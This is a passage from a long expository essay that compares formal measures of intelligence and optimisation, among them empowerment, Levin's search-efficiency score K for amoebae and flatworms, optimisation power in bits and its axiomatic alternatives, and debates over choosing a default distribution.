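Friston has replied that the free energy principle is a general principle, like the principle of stationary action in physics, and that experiments can test only the particular models people build with it, not the principle itself. He and his colleagues have also distinguished simple systems that synchronise, such as two pendulum clocks on one beam, from systems that model the consequences of their possible future actions. Both replies are reasonable. But if modelling those consequences is what separates an engineer from a pendulum, then looking ahead defines intelligence,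 and reducing free energy is only a way of describing it.

*Active Inference* (2026) connects the theory to empowerment by distinguishing the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. A traveller who knows nothing about how the hut's three switches are wired has 3 bits of *objective* empowerment but zero *subjective* empowerment, because as far as they know any setting could give any temperature. After trying all eight settings, they have 3 bits of both. *Active Inference* argues that agents that minimise free energy gain subjective empowerment this way as they explore, without having it as a separate aim.

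### Curiosity plus empowerment

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) goes further and defines an agent as something that sustains itself by balancing curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity leads it into unfamiliar situations, and empowerment leads it to make them controllable. Its formula is a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and a third term for the goals of any optimisers that form inside the system.

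The idea is attractive, but the paper proves very little of it. Kapelko describes agency as arising when a system *minimises* this sum, but if empowerment has a positive weight, minimising the sum would leave the system with fewer options. The paper describes curiosity both as reducing prediction errors and as looking for situations that produce them. These descriptions are compatible if the agent looks for errors now to make fewer later, but the formula has no term for time.

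Kapelko says that the function is smooth and convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley for an optimiser to find. The paper argues only for smoothness, but uses both properties to conclude that agency should emerge quickly in training. Kapelko also calculates that agents make up a tiny fraction of all possible functions, and largely attributes this to the size of the space. The calculation would give much the same answer for any other precisely specified function.

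As evidence for the definition, Kapelko gives a table that assigns six aims useful for most goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, to curiosity, empowerment or both. Kapelko made these assignments by judgment rather than deriving them, and rightly acknowledges that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds".

### Influence without a goal

A traveller at the hut's three switches has 3 bits of empowerment. The best temperature, 21 °C, is also worth 3 bits of optimisation power, because both figures come from the same eight settings. But a traveller who leaves the hut at 0 °C all night still has 3 bits of empowerment, despite having no optimisation power. Empowerment measures the range of temperatures the traveller could set, regardless of which one they choose.

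Klyubin and colleagues give an example that shows the problem is worse. If empowerment were the measure of fitness, animals living in complete darkness would lose their eyes, but an animal that could produce a flash would keep both its eyes and the flash, even if seeing the flash didn't help it.

Realised influence is an even worse guide to steering. Suppose a heating system responds so well to the weather that a room is always at exactly 20 °C. The temperature never varies, so it contains no information about what the heater did, and the system's realised empowerment over the temperature is zero. Ashby's perfect regulator therefore gets the lowest possible score, while somebody who turns the heating up and down at random gets a high one. The information such a regulator needs about the weather is measured as plasticity instead, and Touchette and Lloyd's bound limits how much that information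 can help.

Defenders of empowerment can reply that it was never meant to replace goals. Klyubin and colleagues summarise their advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and options are useful for most goals. With 3 bits of reliable control, a traveller can satisfy a guest who might want any of eight temperatures, but with 1 bit they can offer only two. Empowerment therefore limits how many different goals an agent could serve. Klyubin and colleagues also suggest that evolution favours empowerment, but their simulations selected sensors and limbs for it from the start, so they can't show that natural evolution does too.

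The qualification "everything else being equal" matters because achieving something usually means giving up options. Someone who buys a house has less money for other things, and an engineer who pours a foundation can no longer easily move the bridge. A person who kept every option open would have high empowerment but no home. A definition of intelligence as steering needs a ranking of outcomes. In active inference the ranking comes from the goal distribution, and for Barandiaran and colleagues it comes from the needs of a living body, so neither ranking follows from the amount of influence.

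### Scoring the seven systems

The ball has no alternative actions, so it has no empowerment. Unlike the diver, it also does nothing to change the conditions of its fall.

If the random walker can sense where it lands, it gets the full 2 bits of realised empowerment per step by choosing among four directions at random. But its plasticity is zero because it ignores what it senses, so Abel and colleagues' proposal rightly excludes it.

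A thermostat has plasticity if the room's temperature varies unpredictably. But a thermostat that works perfectly is deterministic, so it has no realised empowerment and fails the same test. It would pass if its switch sometimes stuck at random and this affected the temperature. A definition that makes a thermostat an agent only when it is faulty needs revising. By Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, a thermostat isn't an agent whether working or faulty, because the norm it follows is the householder's.

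The bacterium passes every test here because it responds to sugar, its partly random turns affect what it senses next, and finding food keeps it alive. That makes it an agent, but passing these tests is no evidence that it is clever.

Natural selection has a score only if somebody specifies its signals. If new variants are its actions and their survival is its observations, influence runs in both directions, because the survivors determine which variants can come next. But natural selection has no boundary or needs of its own, so it doesn't fit Barandiaran and colleagues' account.

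The chess program's score depends mostly on whether it breaks ties at random and how many moves it has available, and hardly at all on whether it wins.

The human engineer has high empowerment, because she can build in many places and many ways, and high plasticity, because a soil sample can change her plans. Both depend on where one draws the line between her and her tools. But two engineers with the same site, budget and instruments have the same potential empowerment, even if only one can build a sound bridge.

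## Navigation of problem spaces in living things

Empowerment measures a system's options, whereas Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, and his colleagues start from how well the system reaches its goal. They define intelligence as competent navigation of a space, which can be physical space, the range of shapes a body might take, or the range of ways its genes might be active.

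They borrow the idea from William James, whom they quote as defining intelligence as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) illustrates it with a dog whose goal is on the other side of a fence. The dog can get there by going round, but this takes it further from the goal at first, so a dog that only moved closer would stay at the fence.

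### Same end, different means

*Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) defines a space as a collection of states with some measure of the distance between them. In morphospace, the states are possible anatomical shapes. In physiological space, they are combinations of quantities such as voltages and concentrations. In transcriptional space, each state is a pattern of gene activity.

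If experimenters scramble a tadpole's face, its eyes and jaws take unusual routes as it turns into a frog. They sometimes overshoot and come back, but the frog's face ends up largely normal. When experimenters enlarge the cells that form a newt's kidney tubules, fewer cells go into each tubule, but it still comes out the right size. If the cells are very large, a single cell bends round on itself and leaves a channel of the same diameter.

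The tadpole may only be correcting errors, as a thermostat does. The newt is better evidence of reaching the same end by different means, because bending one cell is a different mechanism from joining several.

Fields and Levin propose that evolution first developed methods of navigation for metabolism, gene activity and growth, and later reused them for movement. Slime moulds are an intermediate case, since they move by growing. Fields and Levin describe navigation in all these cases as minimising free energy, but they say the same of any physical system stable enough to observe over time, so free energy alone doesn't show which systems navigate well.

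### From a problem space to a score

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a score. They adapt the concept of a problem space, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had used to describe how people and computers solve problems. Their version has five parts, P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩:

- S is the set of states, including the starting states and the goal states. For the dog, these are positions in the field.
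- O is the set of operators, or elementary moves, each with a cost in time or energy. The dog's operators are steps.
- C is the set of constraints, which rule out physically impossible moves, such as walking through the fence.
- E is the evaluation, which gives each state a value for the system.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the system takes into account.

The next step is to estimate τ_blind, the average cost of reaching a goal state by a random walk, and τ_agent, the organism's average cost of getting there. The random walk must have the same states, constraints and costs as the organism. *Search efficiency* is then

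K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent).

If a random search takes 1,000,000 steps on average and the organism takes 1,000, the ratio is 1,000 and K is 3. An organism that does no better than chance has a K of 0. The dog that never leaves the fence scores below 0, because a random walker would eventually get around it.

K depends on how much searching the organism did to reach its goal, whereas optimisation power is the same whether the organism took ten attempts or ten thousand.

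Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that the K values of a search's independent stages add up, provided that the ratios multiply. This condition often fails. Suppose an organism runs two successive errands, and for each one a blind search takes 1,000 steps and the organism takes 10. The totals are 2,000 and 20, so K for the whole trip is 2, the same as for each errand, instead of 4.

### Amoebae following a gradient

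Chis-Ciure and Levin first apply the measure to *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that moves towards higher concentrations of a chemical called cyclic AMP. The states are about 500 patches on the cell's surface. The operators are pseudopods, temporary bulges about 3 micrometres long that the cell pushes out roughly every 15 seconds. Tension in the cell's outer layer limits how far the pseudopods can extend. The evaluation is the energy used per unit of distance. The chemical diffuses across the cell in about a third of a second, which they interpret as a horizon of one step. They describe horizon estimates as educated guesses.

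The calculation of K uses different figures. It assumes that food is 100 micrometres away, about ten cell lengths. Other researchers have tracked individual cells, and their results suggest that amoebae without a gradient to follow disperse at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives a blind search time of 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin cite earlier experiments for a time of about 100 seconds with a gradient. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times as efficient as a random walk, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

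They acknowledge that the formula for the blind search is one of several conventions. Another would halve the search time and reduce K to between 1.88 and 2.00. Both formulas roughly describe how long a random walker takes to get 100 micrometres away in any direction. Finding one particular patch of food would take longer, so in this respect the estimate is conservative.

However, 100 seconds seems too short for the amoeba. A cell that advanced 3 micrometres every 15 seconds would need 500 seconds to cover the distance, which would make K about 1.5. The amoeba would be about 35 times faster than a random walk, so the conclusion that it does much better than chance still holds.

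### Flatworms in barium

*Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (Emmons-Bell, Durant et al., 2019) describes flatworms kept in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that let potassium in and out of cells. Their heads degenerated, but the worms then grew new heads that tolerated the barium.

According to Chis-Ciure and Levin's summary, about 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and a complete head by day 37. Worms that then spent 30 days in fresh water lost their tolerance, and barium destroyed their heads again within 24 hours. In the tolerant heads, about 2,700 of 138,026 gene sequences (1.98%) differed in activity.

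To estimate how long a blind search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires changing exactly ten of these 2,700 genes together. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. They suppose that each of the worm's roughly 100,000 stem cells tries a different combination every 30 hours, the time a cell takes to divide. Trying every combination once would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

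The 37 days and the number of active genes come from experiments, while the division time and number of stem cells are biological estimates. The calculation assumes that ten genes are required and that one combination is tried per division. Chis-Ciure and Levin call the result conservative because the random search is limited to the 2,700 genes that matter and uses all the stem cells at once. They also leave out genes whose changes were too small to detect, and changes that cells make to proteins after producing them.

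These choices lower K, but others could lower it much further. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of the calculation the same.

| Assumption | K |
|---|---|
| As published: ten of 2,700 genes, with one combination that works | 21 |
| The search includes all 138,026 sequences | 38 |
| Twenty genes have to change | 44 |
| Five genes have to change | 9 |
| A million combinations of ten would work | 15 |
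| The search includes only 132 genes | 8 |

The figure of 132 comes from a later experiment in Levin's laboratory. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, compared worms that had regrown their heads in barium with intact worms, and found that 132 of about 39,700 genes differed in expression. Of these, 42 also differed in worms that had regrown from tail pieces without barium, so they may have more to do with regrowth than with tolerance. The 2019 experiment had no such comparison. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since the later study used whole worms instead of heads and a different threshold for change. Still, a K of 21 is not a minimum, although Chis-Ciure and Levin claim it is.

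A bigger problem is the assumption that a combination of ten changes does nothing until it is complete. Suppose each correct change made a cell slightly healthier. In one 30-hour round, 100,000 stem cells could try each of the 2,700 single changes many times. If they all then adopted the best one and repeated the process, they would have all ten changes after ten rounds, which would take less than two weeks. This simple rule would have a K of nearly 22, higher than the worm's. Ashby's machines would gain in the same way from settling one unit at a time. A high K may therefore mean only that partial progress is easy to detect.

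### Choosing the space and the goal

The table also shows how much K depends on the experimenter's description of the problem. Levin and his colleagues accept this. Fields and Levin treat problem spaces and goals as hypotheses that an observer should judge by how well they help predict and control a system. Several descriptions of the same worm might be equally useful.

In their view, estimating a system's intelligence also tests the observer's own. Levin's *Bioelectric networks* (2023) suggests that if people had something like a tongue facing into their bloodstream, they would readily recognise the clever things their livers and kidneys do. This is a good reason to look for problem solving in unfamiliar places, but it doesn't help an observer choose between two descriptions that give different scores.

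Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that using K requires researchers to state their assumptions. Their example is a brain circuit with 10,000 neurons and a million connections. A random walk could pass through connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of electrical pulses, and each choice would add a different constant to K. This does little harm when comparing two circuits by the same method, because the constant cancels out. But the constants don't cancel when amoebae, flatworms and brains are put on the same scale, which Chis-Ciure and Levin also want to do. A flatworm's K of 21 for adjusting its genes therefore doesn't show that it searches better than an amoeba with a K of 2 for crossing a dish.

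### What the worm may have inherited

K compares a random search with what the organism does now, so it leaves out any earlier search by natural selection among the organism's ancestors. Fields and Levin argue that this earlier search can't fully explain the flatworms' tolerance of barium. Flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild, so their ancestors could not have evolved a response to it. Their cells also don't divide fast enough to try every pattern of gene activity and keep the survivors.

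However, Fields and Levin also suggest that the cells may recognise barium's effects as a kind of problem their ancestors evolved to solve. Barium changes the voltage across cell membranes, as do other kinds of stress. If one set of genes deals with them all, the worm has very little to search for. Fields and Levin emphasise that nobody yet knows how the worm adapts.

The 2026 experiment is some evidence for this explanation. Of twelve worms that Kapsetaki and her colleagues examined individually, ten had broadly similar patterns of gene activity, and the other two may have formed a second group. This doesn't fit the idea that each worm finds its own solution among many. Worms kept alone and worms kept in groups of 30 differed consistently in only two gene transcripts, so they apparently didn't need to copy one another. Kapsetaki and her colleagues suggest that the successful response may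 be "intrinsically encoded". But if barium tolerance had only one or two solutions, the worms would converge however they searched.

Fields and Levin can reply that applying an old solution to a new problem is a kind of intelligence. This is reasonable and fits James's idea quite well. But a worm that works out a response and one that inherits it get the same K score if both take 37 days. Chollet's formula would at least count the inherited response among the worm's priors.

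### Whether this is cognition

Levin and his colleagues go further and place such systems on a continuum with animals that think. Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss several critics of this position. The philosopher Fred Adams argues that words such as "memory" and "decision" lose their usual meaning when biologists apply them to cells. He holds that real cognition requires representations, which are about something, present it in a particular way and can be false. Another philosopher, Carrie Figdor, objects to assigning the same mental functions to distantly related species without considering how those functions evolved or which structures carry them out. Ignacio Loy and colleagues reviewed experiments on learning by association in single-celled organisms and found clear limits and some results that other researchers could not reproduce.

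To answer Adams, Chis-Ciure and Levin point to flatworms in which experimenters had altered the pattern of voltages across the body. The worms still had one head and looked normal, but when cut, their pieces grew two heads, and did so again in later rounds of cutting. The voltage pattern therefore doesn't match the worm's present body, and Chis-Ciure and Levin regard it as a stored representation of the body the cells will build after an injury.

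This is good evidence that the worm stores a target separately from its current shape. But a thermostat's dial also stores a temperature that the room may not have reached, and few people would say the thermostat thinks about that temperature. Adams could accept all the experiment's results and still ask in what particular way the pattern presents a two-headed worm.

Chis-Ciure and Levin reply to Figdor that their constraints, costs and horizons come from measurements of particular organisms, so the history and structure of each organism do matter. They agree with Loy and colleagues that the experiments are difficult, but doubt there is a sharp line between simple learning and cognition.

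Another objection is that every living thing obviously does better than chance, so calling its regulation cognition adds nothing. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that K turns this fact into a quantity that researchers can compare and test, and that a new use of a word is justified if it leads to discoveries. These are good arguments for measuring search efficiency, but the amoeba's K would be the same if everybody called its behaviour chemotaxis. A stronger defence of the word "cognition" would be an experiment that somebody thought of because they treated cells as having goals, and Levin's group presents its work on regeneration this way. But it is hard to show that no one would have tried the same experiment while thinking only about voltages and growth.

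They concede that K is not by definition a measure of cognition in Adams's sense. *Cognition spaces* (2026), which Levin co-wrote, still finds no unified framework for comparing cognitive systems.

### Search efficiency in the standard cases

The ball's score depends on how the observer describes the slope. If a random walk can go uphill, the ball reaches the bottom much faster than the walk does, and K is high. If gravity counts as a constraint that rules out uphill moves, the random walk also goes down, and K is close to 0. James's idea excludes the ball more clearly, because the ball has no other way past a ridge.

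The random walker has a K of 0 by definition.

A thermostat warms a cold room faster than a switch that turns the heater on and off at random. The advantage is small, because the random switch has the heater on half the time. The thermostat also has only one way to reach its goal.

The bacterium is the case most like the amoeba, and it should also score above 0. Levin and his colleagues would call it modestly intelligent.

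Natural selection could have a score if somebody specified its goal and a random process to compare it with, but both choices are controversial.

If the operators are moves on the board, the chess program's calculations are not counted, and it is far more efficient than a player who picks legal moves at random. A program that examines millions of positions before each move scores much lower if the operators are steps of computation.

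The human engineer fits James's idea best, because she can navigate many spaces and change her methods when one fails. K doesn't capture this breadth because it applies to one problem at a time. Her score for designing a particular bridge might well be below the flatworm's 21.

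## What an outcome should be compared with

Optimisation power depends on the default distribution, just as a flatworm's search efficiency depends on which blind search it is compared with. In the hut, one warm night took one bit of optimisation if earlier guests had set the switches, three bits if coin tosses had set them, and infinitely many if nobody had.

Doing without a default is worse, because a sensible measure has to allow for what would have happened anyway. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) imagined a list of outcomes with "the laws of physics hold" at the top, followed by a vast number of ways to break them. If the list has a trillion entries and each counts equally, a stone lying on the ground scores about 40 bits because it obeys those laws.

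### What chance alone scores

A traveller who set the hut's switches by tossing coins averaged about 1.09 bits a night. Suppose the heater instead has a continuous dial, which the traveller sets at random, with every position equally likely. The average then follows from the formula, though none of the works discussed below gives it. Half the nights will score at least 1 bit, a quarter at least 2, an eighth at least 3, and so on. Counting only whole bits, the average is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Including the fractions of a bit raises it to 1/ln 2, or about 1.44.

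The best of *n* random tries averages (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)/ln 2 bits:

| Random tries | Average score of the best one, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 4.23 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.76 |

If a thousand travellers each turn the dial at random, the luckiest will score nearly 11 bits on average. An observer who hears only about that traveller will be impressed by what was only luck. One good outcome therefore proves little unless the observer also knows how many tries there were and whether somebody picked out the best one.

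Counting the tries isn't enough either. The commenter who noted that a 10-bit result can be evidence *against* an optimiser compared optimisation power to a p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing unusual is going on. The commenter wanted to use the probability of the actual result instead, with and without an optimiser.

Suppose a skilled traveller gets the hut to 21 °C on 90% of nights and to 18 °C on 5%, while a traveller who tosses coins gets each temperature with a probability of 12.5%. A night at 21 °C is then 7.2 times as likely with skill as without it. A night at 18 °C is 2.5 times as likely without skill as with it, even though it scores 2 bits, well above the coin-tosser's average. The probability that a traveller is skilled also depends on how common skill is. If one traveller in ten is skilled, a single night at 21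 °C raises that probability to only 44%, and a second raises it to 85%.

### When the ranking misleads

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, two researchers hoped to do for optimisation what Claude Shannon had done for information, which was a vague idea until he found a way to measure it in bits. They wanted a measure that would reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Optimisation power does not measure this, and an example from their sequel, published three months later, shows why that can be a problem.

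Three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the outcome with utility 3, and another gives an even chance of 0 or 4. The table also includes the default for comparison.

| Choice | Average utility | Average optimisation power, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A sure 3 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Leaving it to chance | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| An even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 |

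The scores put the options in the reverse of the correct order. The even chance scores well because its occasional 4 adds 1.58 bits, while a 0 carries no penalty.

Their first fix was to calculate what fraction of the default's average utility, with the worst outcome's utility set to zero, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. In the hut, the utilities add up to 370, of which 21 °C contributes 100. The fraction is therefore 0.27, which gives 1.89 bits instead of 3.

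Adding a terrible outcome with zero probability raises the score on this measure, although the two researchers wrote that it could make the score arbitrarily low. If the list for the hut includes an impossible fire with a utility of −10,000, every temperature is at least 10,000 points better than the worst outcome, and the differences between temperatures hardly affect the score. The score for 21 °C rises to 2.99 bits, almost what it was before utilities were included. A reader suggested measuring utility from the default instead of the worst outcome, but the default's average utility would then be zero, and the formula would divide by it.

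### Six conditions

The sequel approached the problem from the other end, by listing what a good measure should do:

1. Small changes in the default, the action's results or the utilities make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change it either.
4. An action scores zero if it leaves the average utility where it was by default.
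5. An action with a higher average utility gets a higher score.
6. Tossing a coin to choose between two actions scores the average of their two scores, and likewise for any other odds.

Optimisation power meets conditions 2, 3 and 6 and fails the others. It fails condition 1 because a tiny change in preferences can make the score change abruptly. A traveller who comes to like 18 °C almost as much as 21 °C still scores 3 bits for 21 °C, but the score drops to 2 once they like both equally.

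The two researchers proved that any measure that meets all six conditions has the form

score = (average utility with the action − average utility by default) / scale.

The proof starts from condition 6, which gives each outcome its own score and makes an action's score the average of these. By condition 5, ranking gambles by average score gives the same order as ranking them by average utility. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the scores are the utilities rescaled, perhaps with a constant added. Condition 4 fixes the constant, so only the scale is left to choose.

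In the hut, the default's average utility is 46.25. If the scale is the gap between the utilities of 21 °C and 0 °C, reliably getting 21 °C scores (100 − 46.25)/100, or 0.54. A reader proposed using the default's standard deviation instead, which measures how widely its utilities spread and gives a score of 1.36. The score is undefined if the scale is zero, which happens with the gap when a traveller likes both temperatures equally and with the standard deviation when the default outcome is certain.

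The conditions also need an exception for a traveller who doesn't care about any of the outcomes, because without it no measure can satisfy conditions 1, 2, 4 and 5 together. Under condition 2, the score stays the same however many times we halve all the utilities. But each halving brings the traveller closer to complete indifference, where condition 4 requires a score of zero.

The two researchers had an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". Expected utility on a new scale isn't interesting, because it adds no information to the utilities we already had. They called their result moderately strong evidence, but not proof, that no measure meets all seven conditions. Nobody has formally defined "interesting", and a scale that depended subtly on the default and the utilities might still be illuminating.

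A critic of the sequel questioned conditions 4 and 5. Somebody who wants money can take a menial job or successfully rob a person at gunpoint. If the job pays more, it scores higher under condition 5, although the robbery may be much harder to pull off. One answer was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation, so a difficult feat that brings little benefit needn't impress us. Both views are reasonable, but the first requires a measure of how rare a result is, and the second a measure of how much it is worth to the system.

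### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up condition 6. His proposal starts from disturbance, meaning how far an action shifts the probabilities away from the default, for better or worse. An action's score is the *least* disturbance that would achieve an average utility at least as high. The sequel measures disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

score = the smallest KL(default ‖ *P*), for any distribution *P* at least as good as the action's.

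Suppose a room is equally likely to be warm or cold by default, and a traveller makes it warm 90% of the time. Of the distributions that do at least as well, the traveller's own is the closest to the default, so the score is its divergence from the default, 0.74 bits. If the traveller also rearranges the furniture, the room is disturbed more, but the score is still 0.74 bits because the traveller could have made the room warm just as often without moving the furniture.

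The Kullback–Leibler divergence changes if the two distributions swap places, and here the order matters a good deal.

| Chance of a warm room | KL(default ‖ *P*), as published | KL(*P* ‖ default) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |

An infinite score for reliably winning a coin toss seems excessive. Swapping the divergence's two arguments gives 1 bit, the same as optimisation power. The sequel treats the divergence as only one option, so this fault looks fixable without giving up the idea.

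When an action lowers the average utility, the sequel subtracts the least disturbance needed to get back to a result as good as the default. This ranks the options correctly in the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4: the sure 3 scores 0.14 bits, leaving it to chance scores 0, and the even chance of 0 or 4 scores −0.02.

The drawback is that the score for a mixture of strategies is no longer the average of their separate scores. A traveller who tosses a coin each night between doing nothing and warming the room 90% of the time will have a warm room on 70% of nights. This scores 0.13 bits, although the average of the two strategies' scores is 0.37. Garrabrant's measure therefore rates the whole spread of results and can't be divided into scores for single nights.

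### Utility as description length

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth connected utilities with bits in a different way, without a default. An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely things. In Morse code, for example, "e" is a single dot and "q" takes four symbols. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits to describe an outcome of probability *p*.

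Given a utility function *u* over finitely many outcomes, we can make better outcomes more likely by assigning each outcome a probability proportional to 2^(α*u*), where α is any positive number. In a code matched to these probabilities, the description length of each outcome is a constant minus α*u* bits, so raising the average utility is equivalent to shortening the average description. For example, a builder who turns a pile of timber into a house moves the world into a state that has a short description in a code that gives houses high probability.

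The number of bits saved depends on α, which can take any value. If a warm room is worth 1 and a cold one 0, warming the room saves 1 bit when α is 1 and 10 bits when α is 10, even though the traveller's preferences are the same in both cases. Wentworth points this out, and his aim was to interpret utilities, not to compare optimisers. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains, the bits saved are units of utility, so multiplying the utilities also multiplies the measured optimisation.

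One reader thought that real systems might set the scale, because they don't always choose the better option and are more likely to choose it when the difference is large. In this example, α would be 1 for a traveller who picks the warm room twice as often as the cold one, and about 10 for one who picks it a thousand times as often. But α would then measure how consistent the traveller is, and a perfectly consistent person could still be cold in a sealed room with no heater.

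### Forgetting the agent

Abram Demski objects to the default itself. In Yudkowsky's example of a drive to the airport, the natural default is a friend who turns at random at every junction. But Yudkowsky doesn't believe that his friend drives like that, since he expects every route to end at the airport. To construct the default, he has to forget that the friend is an agent while remembering everything else about the city, which he can do only if he already knows where the agent is. Demski concludes that optimisation power is useful only as a check after we have found an agent.

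Altair replied that people do this kind of forgetting all the time. Someone who climbs a hill expecting a forest and finds a grid of houses can use the expected forest as the default, because they hadn't known about the builders. To judge a competent friend, they can imagine a typical person in the friend's place. Demski agreed that people can do this, but doubted that anyone could formalise it satisfactorily without assuming some way to detect agents.

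Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* offers a default comparison that doesn't single out an agent. It averages the change in score over many starting states of the whole system, then compares the change in one run with that average. Suppose a valley has eight equally likely patches of ground, ranked from highest to lowest, and a ball always ends up in the lowest. The average gain is 1.91 bits. A ball that starts in the highest patch gains 3 bits, which is 1.09 above average, while one that starts in the second-lowest gains 1 bit, which is 0.91 below. The differences from the average sum to zero over all starts, so the valley as a whole gets a score of zero, which seems right.

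However, Flint's chamber of builders would also average zero if every starting state included the builders. To credit the builders with optimisation, the average has to include many arrangements of the same atoms that contain no builders, and Altair expects these to outweigh the few that do. The result then depends on the choice of starting states, as it previously depended on the choice of default. In some systems, no choice of starting states helps. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* notes that optimisation is in some sense impossible in an *ergodic* system, where every run eventually spreads out over all the possible states.

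Demski's own proposal uses an observer's honest beliefs. Roughly, Alice sees Bob as optimising for a goal if, on learning his choice, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. This test gives only a yes or no, but it can also rank people. If Alice would still copy Carol after learning Bob's choice, but wouldn't copy Bob after learning Carol's, she trusts Carol more. Altair objected that children are clearly agents, though he does everything better than they do. Demski answered that children often surprise adults in pursuit of their own goals, and that an observer can also adopt a more limited point of view than their own. The second answer lets the observer choose how much to forget, which is much like choosing a default.

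### Tacos and tidy rooms

Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but a reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that counting possible states would give both feats the same score. We can correct this by making tacos less likely by default in the desert. If the default chance is one in four in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, getting a taco scores 2 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. But the reader argued that working out the right default is the same problem as working out what makes a task hard, so the formula only converts a solution to that problem into bits.

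The same reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet the scores for pressing them differ enormously. Altair replied that optimisation belongs to the whole system, including the buttons, and that it makes sense to ask what one part would do in other surroundings only when that part is responsible for the result. That is fair, but anyone who wants to compare two button-pressers still needs a different definition.

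Another reader, Garrett Baker, worried that if a score depends on surprise, learning how an agent works would lower the agent's score. Somebody who writes an optimising program, and so knows where it will end up, would have to say that it isn't optimising, and to somebody with complete knowledge, nothing would count as an optimiser.

Altair gave three answers. First, the score is how surprising the result would be to somebody who believed there was no optimiser, so knowing about the optimiser doesn't change it. Second, he separated the measure from the definition. Optimisation is movement up an ordering, whatever number we attach to it, just as an object has a length but isn't defined as "a thing with a length". Third, he hoped to replace probabilities with Kolmogorov complexity, though he was still working on the mathematics. The molecules in an ice cube take less information to specify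 than those in the same amount of liquid water, and he regards this as a fact about the ice and not about anyone's beliefs. Apart from the choice of reference machine, the obvious difficulty is that a simple state needn't be a desirable one. For example, a house emptied by burglars takes less information to describe than it did when it was furnished.

His first answer is the strongest, and an example from the same discussion illustrates it. Somebody builds a robot to tidy a room and thinks the room has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without it. If the robot tidies the room, the score is 11 bits. The score doesn't come from doubt about the robot, and it would be higher if the builder were more confident that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy.

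But an observer who knew for certain that the room would have stayed untidy would have to give the robot infinitely many bits, and one who knew that somebody else would have tidied it would give the robot none. Full knowledge doesn't make optimisers disappear, as Baker feared it would, but it makes every score either zero or infinite. Useful scores in between require some uncertainty about what would have happened otherwise.

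The reply proposed a controlled experiment for readers who distrusted imaginary alternatives. An experimenter would set up the same messy room with and without the robot and record what happens, replacing opinion with observation. But if the rooms were identical down to the last atom and physics were deterministic, every trial without the robot would end the same way. To get 1 in 2,048, the experimenter needs rooms that differ, and has to decide which rooms to include.

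### What would settle the matter

The six conditions can't determine which default to use, because they all take the default as given. A theorem that picked out one default would need further conditions, and nobody in this literature has proposed a convincing set. The sequel's most promising suggestion is to require scores to add up across stages of optimisation, as Shannon required the information in independent events to add up. The score for going from one distribution to a third, by way of a second, would have to equal the sum of the scores for the two steps. This would limit how defaults relate to one another, but perhaps not which default to start from.

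In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair accepts that there isn't always an objective starting point. His example is a rocket that carries samples home from another planet. The default could be that the samples are equally likely to be anywhere in the space around the two planets. It could instead cover only the places the rocket's fuel could take them, or only the orbits with the right energy that pass through the launch site. The more an observer assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival is.

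Giving up probabilities would avoid the choice, but it would make a whole run harder to judge. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers how to do this from rankings alone. Ranks can't be averaged meaningfully, so an observer must pick one moment, such as the worst or the median. Judging by the worst moment favours the agent that lets things deteriorate least, so it is a poor test of an agent that accepts a setback to gain later.

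Some comparisons don't depend on the default. For a fixed ranking, a better outcome never scores fewer bits than a worse one. Suppose one traveller is at least as likely as another to reach 21 °C, at least as likely to reach 18 °C or better, and so on down the ranking. Then the first traveller's average score is at least as high under every default that gives both of them finite scores. Altair's measure could rank the two agents in the earlier four-state example either way only because neither had this advantage. One was more likely to reach the best state, and the other was more likely to reach at least the second-best. Arguing about defaults won't show which of two such agents did better by its own standards, because that depends on how much each outcome is worth to them.

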